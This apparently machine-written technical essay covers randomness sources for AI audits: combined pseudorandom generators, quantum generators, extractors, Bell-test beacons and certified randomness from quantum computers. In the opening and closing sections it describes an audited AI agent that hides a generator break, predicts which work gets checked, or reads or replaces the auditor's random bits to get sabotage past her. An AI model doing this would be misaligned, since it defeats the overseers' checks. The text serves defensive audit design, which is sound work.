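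If a break in a generator stays secret, an auditor will go on using the generator, and every later draw is at risk. AI systems found several of the cryptographic results of 2026, so the AI under audit might be the first to find such a break, and it would have a reason not to report it.

The auditor can limit this risk by drawing a new seed for each audit after the agent has handed in its work. The agent then has no earlier output from that seed to analyse, which most attacks on the generator require. When one seed has to last for months, she can run two generators that depend on different assumptions, such as AES and ChaCha20, with independent seeds, and XOR their outputs. An agent has to break both to predict the result. CIRG recommends the same kind of combination for encryption. It takes very little extra computation in an audit, because choosing 50 files requires only a few hundred random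 bits.

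## Hardware and quantum sources of randomness

Even two combined pseudorandom generators can be broken, but an auditor can avoid that risk by taking her random values from a physical process, such as rolling dice.

Operating systems collect physical noise, but they usually use it only to seed a cryptographic generator. To be safe from a predictor with unlimited computation, the auditor has to use the physical bits directly. This is practical for an audit, because choosing 50 pieces out of 1,000 takes only about 282 bits. But she needs some assurance that these bits are nearly uniform and that nobody else can predict them.

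### Thermal and quantum generators

Many hardware generators amplify thermal noise, the small voltage fluctuations that heat causes in a resistor. They output 1 if the voltage is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (Galvão, de Lima and colleagues, 2026) classes such noise as apparent randomness, because it comes from the motion of more charge carriers than anyone can track. As with dice, the result is unpredictable only to a predictor without the necessary measurements.

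A quantum generator makes a measurement whose result quantum theory cannot predict with certainty. In one simple design, a photon hits a half-silvered mirror, and two detectors register whether it passed through or bounced off. According to the theory, each result has a probability of one half, and no further information would improve the prediction.

Real devices add ordinary noise to the quantum signal. One detector may be more sensitive than the other, which biases the bits. A detector also needs a moment to recover after each photon, so it is less likely to fire twice in a row. A September 2026 report by the European standards body ETSI warns that the output can pass statistical tests and still give an attacker clues. *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that AI could help an attacker find patterns from a device's sensors and power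 supply, or match its electromagnetic signals to the numbers it produces. According to the ETSI report, this would probably take considerable time and effort.

### Turning weak randomness into uniform bits

Von Neumann proposed a way to remove bias from random bits. His method reads the bits in pairs, outputs 0 for the pair 01 and 1 for the pair 10, and discards 00 and 11. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, the pairs 01 and 10 both have probability 0.24, so the output is exactly uniform. The method fails if the bits influence one another or if the bias drifts.

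No fixed procedure can extract a random bit from every source, even if the sources have almost as much min-entropy as possible. Any rule that turns n raw bits into one output bit gives the same output, say 1, for at least half of all n-bit strings. A source that picks uniformly among those strings has at least n − 1 bits of min-entropy, but the rule's output is always 1.

A seeded extractor avoids this problem by choosing the rule at random. One common type, the Toeplitz extractor, computes each output bit as the sum, modulo 2, of a randomly chosen subset of the raw bits. If the raw string has k bits of min-entropy and the extractor outputs m bits, the output differs from uniform by at most

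½ × 2^(−(k − m)/2).

This difference limits the advantage of every distinguisher, including one with unlimited computation.

Suppose a thermal source produces 1,000 independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.6. The most likely string is all 1s, with probability 0.6^1000, so the string has about 737 bits of min-entropy. If the extractor outputs 657 bits, their distribution differs from uniform by at most 2^−41, or about 4.5 × 10^−13.

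The extractor's seed in this example has 1,656 bits, more than the output. But the user can publish it or reuse it for other raw strings, as long as it is independent of them. If a manufacturer knew the seed before building the device, it could make the raw bits satisfy 263 equations that fix 263 of the 657 output bits, and the raw string could still have 737 bits of min-entropy. The user can rule this out by drawing the seed only after the device has produced the raw bits.

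### Certifying a device that nobody trusts

An extractor needs a reliable lower limit on its source's min-entropy, and this limit usually comes from a model of the device. But a dishonest manufacturer could sell a box that contains only a cryptographic generator whose key it has kept. Kulikov, Storz and colleagues (2024), in *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification*, compare such a box to a printed book of random numbers, which are already known to anyone with a copy. The user therefore has to certify how the device produced the numbers, and a Bell test lets her do this without opening it.

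In a Bell test, two stations play a game. In each round, each station receives a random setting, 0 or 1, and must answer 0 or 1 before any signal could reach it from the other station. The stations win if their answers are equal, except when both settings are 1, when they win if the answers differ.

With answers prepared in advance, the stations can win for at most three of the four pairs of settings. To win for all four, Alice's answer to 0 would have to equal both of Bob's answers, so Bob's two answers would be the same. Alice's answer to 1 would then have to equal one of them and differ from the other, which is impossible. They can therefore win at most 75 percent of rounds on average. If they measure pairs of entangled particles, they can win up to about 85.4 percent.

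If a predictor could foresee the answers to every possible setting, the stations might as well have prepared them, and they would win at most 75 percent of the time. More generally, if the stations win a share w of rounds without signalling, nobody can foresee a station's answer with probability greater than

5/2 − 2w.

For w = 78.4 percent, the limit is about 93 percent, so each answer contains at least 0.1 bits of min-entropy. The limit applies however much computing power the predictor has, and even if the predictor built the devices.

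Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, list the assumptions:

- No signal travels faster than light, so neither station can learn the other's setting in time.
- The settings are independent of the devices.
- The measurements of time and distance are accurate.
- The equipment that records the answers works correctly and is secure.

If the devices could predict the settings, they could win every round with prepared answers. A cryptographic generator could supply the settings, but the certificate would then depend on the assumption that the devices have limited computing power. That assumption has to hold only until the devices have answered.

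### A public beacon and an imperfect source

Kavuri and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025 an experiment that runs a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes fresh random numbers. NIST sends entangled photons to two stations about 110 metres apart in Boulder, Colorado, where hardware random number generators choose the measurement settings. Light takes about 0.37 microseconds to travel between the stations, and each station has to record its result before information about the other's setting could arrive.

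Each run has 15 million rounds and takes about a minute. The University of Colorado checks whether the answers contain at least 820 bits of min-entropy, and if so extracts 512 bits. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded, and software errors caused most of the failures. The combined error is at most 2^−64. On average the stations needed 10.8 seconds to produce the 820 bits, or roughly 3,300 rounds per bit.

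NIST, the university and an outside service called DRAND share the work, so none of them controls the result. The university publishes its analysis method before the test. NIST then commits to the raw data with a hash, and DRAND releases the seed for the extractor only after that. Each party includes hashes of the others' records in its own, so nobody can secretly rewrite one record without rewriting the rest.

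The finished beacon still depends on some computational assumptions. A program expands the DRAND value into the long seed that the extractor needs, so the seed isn't truly uniform. The beacon also relies on hash functions to protect its records. The Bell test limits what a predictor with unlimited computation can know about the raw answers, but the proof that the 512 bits are nearly uniform does not fully hold against such a predictor.

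The experimenters also need random bits to choose the settings. Kulikov and colleagues at ETH Zurich addressed this problem by allowing the settings to be slightly predictable. Their proof holds even if a predictor can guess each bit from the input source with up to 50.75 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for a perfectly random bit. They connected two superconducting circuits through a cooled 30-metre link and ran about 1.34 billion rounds in nine hours, of which the stations won about 78.4 percent. The experiment produced 20,431,465 bits with an error of 10^−12. According to Nanowerk (2026), the result appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

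A cheaper approach is to trust part of the device. *可自测的硅光子量子随机数生成器芯片制成* (张, 2026) describes a silicon chip from the National University of Singapore that requires trust in its light source but not in its detectors. The chip measures known states of light, compares the results with the predictions of quantum theory, and stops if they disagree. It produces only 64 bits a second, which is enough for an audit list every five seconds, while conventional quantum generators can exceed 100 billion bits a second.

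### Certification by a hard computation

A client who rents a quantum computer over the internet can't check how far apart its parts are. *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used response time as evidence instead. The client sent quantum circuits, which are lists of operations on quantum bits, to a 56-qubit machine run by the company Quantinuum. For each circuit, the machine had to return one measured 56-bit string, which took 2.15 seconds on average. Simulating a circuit exactly would have taken Frontier, then the most powerful supercomputer, about 100 seconds.

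The client then simulated 1,522 of the 30,010 circuits to check whether the returned strings were among the more likely ones. Perfect quantum sampling scores about 1 on this test, and guessing scores about 0. The machine scored 0.32, just above the required 0.3.

A cheating server could have simulated some circuits, and simulated strings might contain no fresh randomness. Liu and colleagues calculated that a server with four times Frontier's power would still have needed to measure at least 1,297 circuits on a quantum computer. They count 55 bits of min-entropy for each and subtract 22 to allow for error, which gives

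1,297 × 55 − 22 = 71,313 bits.

An extractor turned these into 71,273 nearly uniform bits. At the same error level of one in a million, the certified amount falls to about zero if the server has six times Frontier's computing power.

This analysis assumes that the server either measures or simulates each circuit without knowing which ones the client will check. But the client's generator started from a seed of only 32 bits. If the same seed also selects the circuits to check, a server could try all 4.3 billion seeds early in the run and then simulate only the 1,522 circuits that will be checked. Frontier alone would have about 42 seconds for each, enough to score about 0.42 without a quantum computer. The client can prevent this attack by waiting until the server has answered and then using fresh random bits to choose which circuits to check.

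*Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (Liu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment, which greatly reduced the time available for cheating. The client revealed how to measure the qubits only at the last moment, and the answer came back about 30 milliseconds later. A cheating computer more than about 4,500 kilometres from the client couldn't have taken part, because a signal couldn't have travelled there and back in that time. The machine used 64 of its 98 qubits and scored 0.586.

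A Bell test protects against even a predictor with unlimited computation, because the laws of physics rule out prepared answers. The quantum-computer experiments have to assume that the server's computation is limited, since an unlimited server could simulate every circuit and return strings it had chosen in advance. That assumption has to hold only during the run. A faster simulation discovered later wouldn't reveal the bits already produced, whereas breaking a pseudorandom generator can expose its old output.

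The assumption is contested. *Ideal random quantum circuits pass the LXEB test* (2026) describes experiments of this kind as being in a "prolonged battle" with classical simulation. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) warns that dishonest suppliers could fake evidence of quantum performance, especially where experimenters test small circuits and extrapolate to large ones. Liu and colleagues avoided extrapolation by simulating the full-sized circuits they checked. This limits how hard the circuits can be to simulate, because nobody can check the output of a circuit that no classical computer can simulate, according to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026). A better approximate simulation method might help only a cheat, whereas a better exact method would help the client just as much.

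### Are quantum outcomes random at all?

The orthodox, or Copenhagen, interpretation of quantum mechanics treats measurement results as irreducibly random. Vervoort (2013), in *Does Chance hide Necessity?*, argues that experiments have not settled whether they are, because Bell's theorem leaves several deterministic accounts open. The main interpretations disagree about what happens in a measurement, but they largely agree on what a predictor inside the world could learn beforehand, which matters for an audit.

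**Collapse theories** add genuine chance to the laws of physics. In the best-known version, by Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, each particle's wave function suddenly contracts about once every 300 million years on average. A detector contains so many particles that millions of these contractions happen in it every second, which quickly forces a single result. No result exists before then, so a predictor can know only the probabilities.

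**Bohmian mechanics** is deterministic. Particles always have exact positions, a wave guides their motion, and the initial positions determine every result. But if these positions follow the usual quantum distribution, nobody inside the world can learn them precisely enough to improve on the quantum probabilities. A predictor that knew them more precisely could foresee results and perhaps also send signals faster than light. This would require a departure from the usual distribution, and physicists have found no sign of one.

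**Many-worlds** theory is deterministic too, but every possible result occurs, each in its own branch. Even a predictor that knew the whole future wave function couldn't name the one result the auditor will see, because several later auditors will see different results. A safety guarantee then becomes a statement about the weight of branches. For example, the agent's 35 percent chance of getting 20 sabotaged pieces past the auditor means that it succeeds in branches with about 35 percent of the total weight. Philosophers disagree about why these weights should guide decisions as probabilities do. Once the device has made its measurement, each branch contains a definite record that a predictor in that branch can read.

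**Superdeterminism** rejects the assumption that the settings are independent of the devices. It holds that a common cause in the past determines both, so a Bell test cannot certify randomness. In principle, a predictor that knew enough about the past could foresee every draw, but no superdeterministic theory has yet provided a usable way to do so. In 2018 physicists used light from distant quasars to choose the settings, so any common cause would have to date back at least 7.8 billion years. Critics object that the same reasoning would undermine every randomized experiment, including drug trials. Vervoort nevertheless considers superdeterminism a neglected option, and no experiment can rule out every version of it.

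### Could a program produce the outcomes?

A deterministic world might produce its quantum results with an algorithm, the way a computer produces pseudorandom numbers. Bendersky, Senno and colleagues prove in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (2016) that such an algorithm would make faster-than-light signalling possible.

Suppose each station's box computes its answer from both settings and the round number. The boxes can win more than 75 percent of the time only if at least one of them, say Bob's, responds to Alice's setting in infinitely many rounds. Someone who sees only the answers may not detect this dependence. But if Bob knew the program, he could choose a setting for which his answer reveals Alice's setting, and she could use this to send him a message.

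Bob can learn the program by trying all programs that run within some time limit and using the first one that fits every answer so far. If the limit is high enough, he settles on a program that works after finitely many mistakes. To collect examples, he needs some rounds in which he already knows Alice's setting, so the two agree on a schedule of learning rounds and message rounds.

A regular schedule might fail because, if they learned only in odd rounds, Bob might settle on a program that is right in odd rounds and wrong in even ones. A truly random schedule would work, but it would require uncomputable values in a world assumed to be computable. Bendersky and colleagues instead use a computable schedule that no betting strategy within the boxes' time limit can exploit. Pseudorandomness is enough here because the boxes' computing time is limited.

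The proof requires a known time limit on the boxes' computation. Bendersky and colleagues justify this assumption with a physical bound on computing speed of about 5 × 10^50 steps a second for a kilogram of matter. But the proof sets no limit on how long Bob needs to learn the program, and he can never be sure that he has finished. If the program contained a secret 256-bit key, he might have to try about 2^256 programs. A world that ran on a good cryptographic generator could therefore look random to every observer with feasible computing power. The theorem rules out such a world only if signalling must be impossible even for an observer with unlimited computing power.

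The result also doesn't rule out Bohmian mechanics, whose initial conditions need not be computable. *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) contains a related theorem that sets no time limit on the boxes. If no program can compress the sequences of settings, and the stations can't signal each other, then certain quantum correlations imply that the sequences of answers are also uncomputable.

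Alastair Abbott, Cristian Calude and Karl Svozil derived incomputability without using two distant stations. They started from the Kochen–Specker theorem, which applies to quantum systems with at least three distinguishable states. Under the theorem, the possible measurements on such a system can't all have predetermined results if each result must be the same whichever compatible measurements accompany it. Abbott and colleagues strengthened this to identify particular measurements without predetermined results. For example, a device can prepare a particle with three possible spin values so that its spin along one axis is zero, then measure its spin along a perpendicular axis, getting +1 or −1 with equal probability.

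They add the principle that if someone could compute a result in advance with certainty, a definite value must already have existed. It follows that if the device ran forever, no program could correctly output infinitely many of the results with their positions in the sequence.

Critics can reject either premise. In Bohmian mechanics, for example, a result may depend on which other measurements accompany it. Even without the theorem, if the results are independent coin tosses, as quantum theory predicts, the sequence is Martin-Löf random, and so uncomputable, with probability 1. Abbott and colleagues make uncomputability certain, but only by adding their premises. No experiment can distinguish certainty from probability 1 here, because every experiment yields a finite list of results, and a program can print any finite list.

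Incomputability also doesn't limit how often a predictor can guess correctly, and an auditor needs that limit. Consider a sequence with truly random bits at positions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zeros everywhere else. With probability 1 no program can output the whole sequence, but a predictor that always guesses 0 is almost never wrong. Even the stronger property that Abbott and colleagues prove allows sequences that are almost entirely zeros, although no program can list infinitely many of the zeros' positions without error. A cryptographic generator's output is computable, but it can still protect an audit from a predictor with limited computing power.

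### What a physical source adds to an audit

Fresh quantum bits can protect an audit against a predictor with unlimited computation if the predictor cannot read, influence or replace the device. An AI agent is more likely to violate one of these conditions than to discover new physics. It may be able to read the bits from the auditor's computer before she uses them. If it controls the software that delivers the bits, it may also be able to replace them with its own. A Bell test in Colorado can't detect that change because it happens on her machine.

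An outside beacon keeps the device out of the agent's reach. The auditor announces which future pulse she will use, waits for the agent to hand in its work, and turns the pulse's 512 bits directly into a list using a rule she published beforehand. She should fetch the pulse over a connection the agent doesn't control and compare it with other parties' records.
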